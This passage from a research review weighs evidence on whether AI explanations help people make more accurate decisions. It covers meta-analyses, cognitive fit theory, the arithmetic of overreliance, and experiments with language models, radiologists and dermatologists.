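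| Reoffending and forest cover | All three | Feature importance most effective |
| Hate speech in tweets | Feature attribution, counterfactuals | Feature attribution more effective |
| Loan repayment | Feature attribution, counterfactuals | No significant difference |
| Neurological diagnosis | All three | No consistent benefit from any |
| Insulin doses | Rules, examples | No significant difference |

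No format was best in every experiment, but examples did best in both experiments with photographs, and they helped people catch the AI's mistakes about meals. The reason may be that people can compare pictures at a glance, while they have to compare two loan applicants detail by detail. However, a pattern noticed after seeing only seven results could easily be chance. The insulin experiment also doesn't fit the pattern well, because examples had the highest average there even though they consisted of written facts.

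Explanations in the same format can differ in how much they help. In an experiment on furniture prices, people did significantly better than unaided people when a method called LIME calculated how much the furniture's size affected the price, but not when two other methods, SHAP and GAM, produced the same kind of explanation. According to Haag's summary of another article, on reoffending and credit ratings, the effect on accuracy varied between four feature attribution methods. A designer who has chosen a format therefore still has to choose and test a method.

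Making explanations interactive seems to matter less. Schemmer and colleagues include an experiment in which some people saw fixed feature attributions and others could change a person's details and watch the prediction change. The experiment had three versions, with 216 people in each. Accuracy in the best and worst versions differed by 1.0 point when people guessed professions from biographies, 1.3 points when they predicted violations of pretrial release, and 2.5 points when they predicted reoffending. None of these differences was significant, though a difference of about 3 points would have been with groups of this size.

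Finally, the best format can depend on what researchers measure. In the abstract of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) highlight the benefits of counterfactual explanations. But Haag reports in an appendix that feature importance improved performance in their experiment and counterfactuals did not. The study also measured completion time, trust, how socially competent the AI seemed and how well people thought it explained itself. A format can do well on several of these without making decisions more accurate.

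### Cognitive fit theory

Haag argues that formats have no consistent ranking because a format's value depends on how well it suits the task. The argument draws on cognitive fit theory, which Vessey set out in 1991 in an analysis of research on graphs and tables. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from both the task and the information they are given. If the form of the information suits the task, they can use it directly. Otherwise they have to translate it first, which takes effort and leads to mistakes. For example, a graph makes it easy to see whether sales are rising, but a table is better for finding the exact figure for March.

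The theory would explain why photographs of similar mushrooms help someone using AI advice to identify a mushroom. It could also explain why counterfactuals do little for someone sorting cases quickly. To use a counterfactual, the reader has to imagine a different case, which Haag suggests is useful for exploring how a system behaves but unnecessary for a quick yes-or-no decision.

Haag cites several earlier studies in support. In Herm's 2023 experiment on medical images, people reported less mental effort and performed better when explanations showed why the AI had given its answer than when they showed how the model worked or what would have changed the answer. In Bauer and colleagues' study of an investment task, feature attributions changed how people weighed information about borrowers and sometimes made their decisions worse.

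These results are consistent with cognitive fit, but they are weak evidence for it. Herm's experiment used only one task, so the better format might have been easier to use on any task. Explanations of why the AI gave its answer count as a good fit for medical images, where they helped, and as a possible misfit for investments, where they sometimes hurt. The theory can explain any outcome if researchers decide what fits only after seeing the results.

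The lack of a significant difference between formats does not favour the theory either. Averages would be similar if each format suited some tasks and not others, but also if no format had much effect on any task. If fit were important, results would vary more within each format, because the same format would help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others. Much of the variation in Haag's data comes from five extreme results. Fit could explain those five, but Haag does not test whether it does, and there is little variation among the other 63 results for it to explain.

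A direct test of the theory would need at least two tasks and two formats, and the researchers would have to predict in advance which format suits which task. For instance, they could randomly assign people to identify mushrooms or assess loans, with either examples or feature attributions, and use equally accurate AIs. If the theory is right, examples should work better for the mushrooms and feature attributions for the loans. The theory would be weakened if the same format worked better on both tasks, or if a large experiment found almost no difference on either. A gain in accuracy with no reduction in mental effort would also weaken it, because under the theory a good fit works by saving effort.

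None of the 27 articles that Haag summarises appears to report such a test, and Haag notes that researchers often compare formats without considering how they suit the task. Wang and Yin came closest by testing the same formats on two tasks. Feature importance ranked first on both. This is only slight evidence against the theory, which gives no strong reason to expect different formats to rank first on two tasks that both involve making a prediction from a list of facts.

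A proper test would also have to be large. If each format beat the other by 0.1 on the task it suited, researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four groups, or 3,140 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this reversal. That is about four times as many as Wang and Yin recruited for their reoffending task.

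## Whether it matters if the AI is more accurate than the person

The effect of an explanation may also depend on whether the AI or the person is more accurate. No meta-analysis tests this directly, but one shows that relative accuracy is associated with large differences in how well people and AI perform together. Simple arithmetic also suggests how relative accuracy could change what explanations add.

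### One split, two baselines

Vaccaro and colleagues sorted their 370 effect sizes by whether the AI or the person did better alone. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The counts and the augmentation figure in the second row come from the supplement to their preprint.

| Better alone | Effect sizes | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
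| Person | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Part of this difference follows from how synergy is defined, rather than from how well people work with AI.

Synergy compares the combination with the better of the two, so the baseline is the AI in the first row and the unaided person in the second. If people took the AI's answer on a random half of the cases, their accuracy would be midway between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. When the AI is better, they would do better than unaided people but worse than the AI, as in the first row. The gain and the shortfall in that row total 1.28, and the gain is a little over half of that, so people ended up a little over halfway from their unaided performance to the AI's. The negative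 synergy therefore shows little more than that people did not always follow the advice of a more accurate AI.

In the second row, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, because the unaided person is more accurate than the AI. The estimates differ slightly (0.46 and 0.40), presumably because they come from separate models that weight the results differently. In both rows, people did better with AI than without it, and the gain was larger when the AI was more accurate than the person.

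Synergy is positive in the second row, so people must have accepted more of the AI's corrections than of its mistakes. The baseline does not explain the gain. Someone who followed a less accurate AI at random would do worse than alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a simple average of person and AI could never produce synergy. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The gain may be somewhat inflated, though, because this row measures gains over unaided people, and those are the gains for which this data set shows signs of publication bias.

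### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two of the three tasks in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and unaided people 55%. Together they reached 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but unaided people were right 81% of the time. Together they reached 90%, 9 points above unaided people.

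The 225 participants worked either without AI or with a simulated AI that made the same number of mistakes for everyone. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only three of ten cases from two difficult groups, such as pairs of similar birds. Some participants saw only its predictions, while others also saw warnings on the ten difficult cases, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for cases of that type. Unlike explanations, these warnings described how often the AI was right and gave no reasons for its predictions.

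The combined figures of 69% and 90% appear to be for the participants who saw the warnings. Cabrera and colleagues' confidence intervals for that group's gain over unaided people centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds. People who saw predictions without warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than unaided people on any of the three tasks.

In the bird task, the AI was right on only one in five pictures of two similar woodpecker species. On those pictures, people who saw its predictions without a warning did significantly worse than people with no AI. They were good at naming birds but still followed the AI's wrong predictions, which makes the task weaker support for the idea that more accurate people know when to trust an AI.

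On satellite images, unaided people were about 90% accurate, far better than the AI, and using the AI did not significantly improve their accuracy, with or without warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think that people this accurate had little to gain from the AI and could spot its errors unprompted. So people were better than the AI on two tasks, but only one of these produced synergy, and only with warnings.

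The warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the hotel reviews that had them. The gain over unaided people came from the other reviews, where the AI was right 95% of the time, so people only had to follow its advice.

These results concern people working with AI in general and do not show what explanations add to the AI's advice. Haag could not test the AI's accuracy as a moderator, and Schemmer and colleagues split their results only by type of data. Vaccaro and colleagues tested relative accuracy and explanations in separate models. No published meta-analysis appears to test whether the added effect of explanations depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate.

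### How persuasion alone can raise accuracy

Without a pooled estimate, it helps to work out what to expect. Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the rate at which people follow it when it is right, and w the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. With only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction is automatically correct, so

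accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

For people who saw examples in the experiment on meals, this gives 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74, or 74%.

Researchers call following wrong advice *overreliance*, and w measures it. People judge advice well if r is high and w is low. But an explanation can raise accuracy without improving this judgement. Suppose that people who see the AI's advice without explanations follow it 85% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and that explanations raise both rates by 5 percentage points. The table shows how their accuracy changes.

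| AI alone (%) | Advice only (%) | Advice with explanation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76.0 | 79.0 | +3.0 |
| 60 | 67.0 | 68.0 | +1.0 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 58.0 | 57.0 | −1.0 |

The gap between r and w stays at 25 points in every row, so people get no better at telling good advice from bad. They only agree with the AI more often. If both rates rise by d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × d, so agreeing more often raises accuracy when the AI is right more than half the time. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that explanations helped people judge the advice.

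Assuming equal increases may be too generous. In this example, people reject right advice 15% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, so there are more people left to persuade when the AI is wrong. Suppose an explanation persuades one in five of the people who would have rejected the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Then r rises by 3 points to 88% and w by 8 points to 68%. Accuracy rises by only 0.8 points with an 80% accurate AI, and falls by 1.4 points with a 60% accurate AI.

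This second kind of persuasion follows a simple rule. If explanations win over a share f of all remaining disagreements, then

change in accuracy = f × (AI alone − advice only).

The rule also holds for tasks with more than two answers. Persuasion moves people's accuracy part of the way towards the AI's, which helps only if the AI is more accurate than people who already have its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues instead compared the AI with unaided people. An AI can be more accurate than unaided people but less accurate than people who have its advice, and more persuasion would then make decisions less accurate.

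### Experiments that leave less to gain from persuasion

Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's because they doubted what earlier studies had shown. They list eight studies in which people did better with an AI and its explanations, but in each the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, unaided people were 51% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. People in such a study could improve a lot just by agreeing with the AI more often.

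In their own experiment, people who saw predictions and confidence scores were more accurate than the AI on both kinds of review. By the rule above, persuading people to side with the AI in a fifth of the remaining disagreements would therefore lower their accuracy by 1 point on beer reviews and 1.3 points on book reviews. Highlighting slightly lowered accuracy on beer reviews and slightly raised it on book reviews. Neither change was significant, so the results cannot confirm or refute the rule.

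Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. On beer reviews and law school questions, this gain offset the harm that explanations did when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of 1 point on those cancels a loss of about 5 points on the other eight. Overreliance can therefore increase considerably even when the average effect on accuracy is close to zero.

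Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce overreliance by showing some participants highlighted evidence for both answers on the 25 reviews where the AI was least confident. These participants seemed to agree with the AI less on those reviews than people who saw evidence only for its answer, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason is that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews, so a general drop in agreement would lose more correct answers than it gained. To benefit, people had to reject the seven wrong predictions in particular. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did not significantly improve on those chosen by software.

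The toxicity experiment was an even stricter test. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed it so that people could not become more accurate merely by agreeing with the AI more. Participants saw comments from Wikipedia discussions and estimated how many members of a panel had called each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The experimenters picked many comments that the AI had misjudged, aiming for it to be right half the time. Judged against a new panel of 54 people per comment, the AI was right only 37.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for unaided participants.

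With such an AI, accuracy would have fallen by 3 points if the explanations had persuaded people to switch to its answer in a fifth of the disagreements. But the explanations did not persuade people. Participants who saw only the prediction gave the same answer as the AI on 53.5% of comments, compared with 51.9% to 53.3% for those who also saw highlighted words. Accuracy hardly changed either.

The average was stable, but highlighting made people less likely to agree with the AI when it predicted that a comment was toxic and more likely to agree when it predicted that a comment was harmless. The AI highlighted little or nothing in comments it predicted were harmless, and Carton and colleagues found that people were less inclined to question a lack of evidence than evidence they saw. With 80 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, but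 it could have missed a smaller improvement.

Schemmer and colleagues report that confidence scores made people follow the AI less in the dog-breed experiment, while accuracy barely changed. Presumably people rejected some correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

### Recent experiments that separate right and wrong advice

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. They asked 240 people with non-professional experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a short written explanation.

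Explanations raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation and well above Haag's average of 0.09. The planned one-sided test gave p = 0.025, so a two-sided test would be right at the 5% threshold. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They also followed wrong advice slightly more often with explanations (62.3% against 60.0%), but this difference was not significant.

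The effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, even though r rose by 4.7 points and w by only 2.3. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If both rates had risen by 4.7 points, accuracy would still have gone up by 2.35 points, about four-fifths of the actual gain.

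The comparison also includes people who saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its technical details. Excluding them leaves 60 people who saw one prediction with an explanation and 60 who saw one without. Between these two groups, explanations raised r by about 4.1 points and w by about 3.8, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 63.9%. A rise of 4 points in both rates would have increased accuracy by 2 points, close to the observed 2.1. The groups are too small to establish a gain of this size, but the figures look like nearly pure persuasion. If the AI had been right half the time, the same changes in r and w would have added less than 0.2 points.

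In the experiment with separate verdicts, the experimenters set the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its verdict from the photographs agreed with its verdict from the technical details. Agreement was therefore no sign that the AI was right. Showing both verdicts still made people follow the AI more often, by about 5 points when it was right and 6 points when it was wrong. This happened only on cars where the verdicts agreed. Average accuracy was 2.2 points higher, though not significantly so. Overreliance and accuracy can therefore rise together when the AI is usually right.

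Anyone who copied every AI verdict would have been 75% accurate, while the best of the four groups averaged 66.9%. An organisation that only wanted accurate decisions on cases like these would therefore have done better by always following the AI than by using any of the explanations. Where a person has to make the final decision, persuading them to follow the AI more often still improves accuracy, but it leaves less protection against the AI's mistakes.

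Agreeing more often with an accurate AI does not guarantee more accurate decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on a fairly accurate AI when they saw explanations written by a language model, but their average accuracy did not improve. Accuracy should have risen if agreement had increased equally for right and wrong predictions, so either the increase was too small for the gain to show, or people changed their minds disproportionately often when the AI was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the AI after seeing persuasive explanations than after seeing the prediction alone or a neutral explanation.

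### The AI's lead and the added effect in ten comparisons

The experiments described so far allow a rough check on whether explanations help more when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. In the table, the AI's lead is its accuracy minus that of people who received only its advice. Where an experiment tested several explanations, the last column gives their average effect. For reviews, that column covers only the AI-generated highlighting. Most of the participants' scores come from the charts by Schemmer and colleagues. For reviews and law school questions, the advice-only group also saw a confidence score.

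| Task | AI alone (%) | Advice only (%) | AI's lead (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, anchor rule | 83.9 | 70.0 | 13.9 | +3.0 |
| Used-car prices | 75.0 | 61.8 | 13.2 | +2.1 |
| Fat content of meals | 75.0 | 68.0 | 7.0 | +6.0 |
| Reoffending | 69.2 | 63.9 | 5.3 | −3.9 |
| Income, feature attribution | 75.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| Insulin dose | 66.7 | 65.0 | 1.7 | +6.5 |
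| Law school questions | 65.0 | 69.5 | −4.5 | −0.7 |
| Beer reviews | 84.0 | 89.0 | −5.0 | −1.2 |
| Book reviews | 84.0 | 90.5 | −6.5 | +1.2 |
| Online toxicity | 37.5 | 52.5 | −15.0 | −0.2 |

The added effect averages 1.5 points in the six comparisons where the AI was ahead and −0.2 points in the four where it was behind. Persuasion would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference of about 1.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2. The six results also vary widely, and some are based on doubtful figures or very small groups.

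The comparison is also biased towards finding the pattern. If the advice-only group in an experiment does badly by chance, the AI's lead and the added effect both look larger than they are. A positive relationship between the two columns could therefore appear even if explanations did nothing. A proper test would randomly assign people to more or less accurate AIs and to advice with or without explanations, and report r and w for every group.

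### The room for better judgement

Persuading people to follow the AI can at best make them as accurate as it is. To do better than the AI, they have to reject its mistakes more often than its correct predictions, which would help whether the AI was more or less accurate than they were. They might learn to do this from outcome feedback or from Cabrera and colleagues' warnings about woodpeckers.

People in past experiments seem to have had plenty of room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies, one on deceptive text and one on whether reviews were positive or negative. It estimates that explanations could have made people roughly 10% and 15% more accurate, respectively, than the AI's prediction alone, if they had helped people make full use of the information. Because these estimates assume ideal use, ordinary participants would probably gain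 less. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people failed to use.

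## Whether the averages apply to language models and to professionals

In most of the pooled experiments, members of the public judged predictions from conventional classifiers. Many people now get advice from language models, which write out reasons in ordinary sentences, and many who use AI at work are trained for the decisions they make. The averages from these older experiments may not hold for either group.

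### What the pooled studies contain

The appendix to Haag's meta-analysis summarises its 27 articles, which date from 2020 to 2024. Every task, such as judging whether a tweet was offensive, had right and wrong answers. Most explanations were similar examples or feature attributions from methods such as LIME and SHAP. None of the summaries mentions an explanation written by a language model.

The summaries contain little information about how the experimenters recruited participants. Alufaisan and colleagues used paid online workers, and one mushroom study used visitors to an art festival. Only one article, by Gombolay and colleagues, is listed with a medical sample. They ran one experiment on neurological diagnosis with the general public and another with a medical population, and explanations did not consistently help. According to Haag's summary, more experienced participants seemed to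 do worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered a wider range of people, including doctors, students and online workers, but their search ended in June 2023. About 85% of their effect sizes come from tasks with a fixed set of options. The type of participant made no significant difference to synergy or augmentation. However, they tested participant type and explanations in separate models, so this result doesn't show that explanations help doctors as much as online workers.

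Haag calls the meta-analysis a snapshot, because AI support is likely to change and the average effect may change with it. Newer experiments can help check whether it has changed. Haag's figures imply that the true effect in a new setting should usually fall between about −0.3 and 0.5, and Schemmer and colleagues' prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74. A small experiment's result can fall outside these ranges by chance, so its own confidence interval matters too.

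### How a written argument differs from a feature chart

A feature chart can show a loan officer that missed payments counted heavily towards a model's prediction, but not whether they should have. A language model usually gives an argument for its answer instead. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean the details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it.

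Readers can sometimes check such details. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly answers that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gives populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. A reader who divides the first number by the second gets about half and can tell that the answer is wrong.

But a language model can argue just as fluently for a false answer. To create their materials, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer to each of 12 questions and then the wrong one, and it produced an argument every time. Only three of the 12 arguments for wrong answers were self-contradictory, so a careful reader without outside knowledge would often have found no sign of the error.

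### Accuracy when the language model is right and when it is wrong

Kim and colleagues used these arguments in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, which most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The model was right on four of the eight. Half of its answers came with an explanation, and half also came with links to sources.

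Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that participants could not solve. They showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to eight problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, four right and four wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Other groups also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace.

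*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used logic questions from the American law school admission test, chosen so that the model was right on six out of ten. Each group had 20 people.

The table gives accuracy in percent for these experiments and for Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used-car prices. For the exam problems, accuracy means correctly judging whether the model's answer was right. Some figures are calculated from other figures in the papers.

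| Task and explanation | AI right, advice only | AI right, with explanation | AI wrong, advice only | AI wrong, with explanation | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 67.2 | 78.2 | 21.8 | 17.2 | +3.2 |
| Factual questions with links | 73.4 | 79.9 | 31.8 | 23.1 | −1.1 |
| Exam problems, argument for the answer | 60.9 | 75.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | +4.5 |
| Exam problems, reasoning trace | 60.9 | 76.0 | 46.7 | 44.8 | +6.6 |
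| Exam problems, arguments for and against | 60.9 | 67.7 | 46.7 | 53.1 | +6.6 |
| Used-car prices | 69.9 | 74.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | +2.9 |
| Law school questions | 62.5 | 89.2 | 27.5 | 47.5 | +24.0 |

In five of the seven rows, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Persuasion would produce this pattern, which makes the average depend heavily on how often the model is right. Kim and colleagues had the model answer correctly only half the time. If it had been right on 90% of the questions and people had reacted the same way, explanations without links would have raised accuracy from 62.7% to 72.1%. People might react differently to a more accurate model, but experiments with many planted errors probably understate how much explanations raise average accuracy when a model is usually right.

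Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment were more accurate with links to sources than with explanations. Averaged over the model's right and wrong answers, accuracy was 44.5% with neither, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both. Participants clicked on links only about a quarter of the time, but links made them less likely to accept wrong answers. Some wrote that they had rejected an answer because a source contradicted it.

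*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that original text helped people more than a model's account of it. Participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, they did as well as people who had the full document and worked faster. With the explanation, they were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate. The study did not compare explanations with the AI's answers alone, so it does not show how much adding an explanation changes accuracy.

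### Arguments for and against an answer

In the table's exam rows, people who saw two-sided explanations and people who saw the reasoning trace were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups had an overall accuracy of 60.4% and accepted right answers about 21 points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 8 points for people who saw only the answer. The two groups differed in that people who saw the trace were readier to accept any answer. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided explanations genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw those explanations were the only group to become more accurate when the model was wrong.

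Neither result is precise. Even if every judgment were independent, the standard error of the 6.6-point gain would be about 5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The two-sided format may still be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Explanations of tables and puzzles

Language models can also explain the kind of predictions used in the pooled studies. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either incomes or whether students would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

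The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Their test statistics imply that no two conditions differed by more than about 0.27 standard deviations. Much of the extra reliance on the AI occurred when it was wrong. The result is slight evidence against the view that feedback makes explanations useful, although people had little time to learn over 20 scored decisions.

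These written explanations gave participants less new information than an argument about an unfamiliar fact would. Participants could already see the student's absences and study time in a table, so the text mostly described how the model had interpreted them.

Cohen and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on visual puzzles either, in which people worked out which shape completed a pattern. In an experiment with 20 people per group, accuracy was about 57% with a language model's explanation and between 53.5% and 60.5% across all four groups that had AI help. In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were 37.0% accurate alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

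### The large gain on law school questions

The 24-point gain on law school questions is far larger than the others. Persuasion alone can't explain it, because the model was right on 60% of the questions, so copying all its answers would have raised people's accuracy only from 48.5% to 60%. With explanations, people reached 72.5%. They accepted more of the model's right answers and found the right answer more often when the model was wrong, though they still failed to correct over half of its mistakes.

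One possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader of the model's reasoning may notice a step that doesn't hold. Palod and colleagues' participants lacked the physics or mathematics to do this. But explanations didn't help with visual puzzles, which also contain everything needed to solve them. A written description of shapes may be harder to check than a written argument about a written question. Cohen and colleagues did not test either idea directly.

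There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The effect is roughly 1.5 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.2 for groups of 20. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for accuracy when the model was wrong, so one is probably a copying error. Their advice-only group also did surprisingly badly, scoring 11.5 points below the model. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with the same type of question, people who saw predictions and confidence scores beat the AI, and explanations did not improve accuracy further. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that experiment, and these raised accuracy by only 7 points.

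Apart from the law school result, the language-model experiments fall within the range that the pooled studies predict. The gains on factual questions and exam problems are small relative to the variation between people's scores, which is wide because each person answered so few questions, even though the gains look large in percentage points. On eight exam problems, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a gain of 6.6 points is less than 0.4 standard deviations. The law school result's entire confidence interval lies outside even Schemmer and colleagues' wider interval. A larger experiment on similar questions would show whether it is a real exception.

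These experiments do not provide a pooled estimate for language models. They differ in what participants judged, how often the model was right and whether the same people saw both versions, so a simple average of their results would mean little. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI does not provide the estimate either, because its baseline is unaided people.

### A language model's reasoning in radiology

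Professionals might use explanations better because they know enough to spot a bad argument, but they might also need them less. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that bears most directly on both language models and professionals. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

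One group had no AI. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a fourth saw step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The table gives each group's gain over unaided radiologists and the accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis.

| What radiologists saw | Gain over unaided (points) | AI alone (%) |
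|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 | 75 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 | 65 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80 |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation (interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

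Spitzer and colleagues' other results make that conclusion doubtful. GPT-4 was right on one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, and that extra correct diagnosis alone could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When they analyzed only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most. But the advantage of the reasoning remained significant in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

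Step-by-step reasoning also doesn't seem to have helped the radiologists catch more errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. Any benefit from the reasoning probably came from cases where the model was right.

The list of five diagnoses seems to have done more harm. Radiologists who saw it accepted a wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Doctors routinely compare possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but familiarity with a format doesn't necessarily make it safe. These percentages are hard to compare across formats, though, because the model made mistakes on different cases in each.

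If the groups were about equal in size, the 7.2-point gain is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0 to 1.1. This estimate is slightly above the range implied by Haag's figures and within Schemmer and colleagues' interval, but it is uncertain enough that the true effect could lie well inside both.

### Dermatologists and other medical studies

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis show that a small effect can be significant in one sample and not in another. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations brought no further significant improvement among the 116 clinicians in that comparison (p = 0.34). In the later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations produced a significant gain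 of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013).

The two results are compatible, because chance could easily produce the difference between them in samples of this size. The p-value in the first study implies that the average change was about 0.09 times the spread of individual changes, compared with 0.29 times in the second. Both studies compared the same people with and without explanations, so practice could also have affected the results. The gain in the second study is within the predicted range on Haag's scale.

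Some medical results look more favourable because of their baseline. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measures improvement against a standard clinical rule. With the rule, participants identified only 10% of infected patients. With AI they identified between 60% and 62%, whether they saw the contribution of each symptom, similar cases, or only information about the AI's performance. The AI helped, but the explanations added almost nothing to the share of infections found.

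Haag, Schemmer and colleagues, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not separately estimate what explanations add for professionals. The radiology and melanoma results are consistent with the general range, but that range includes both useful gains and real losses.
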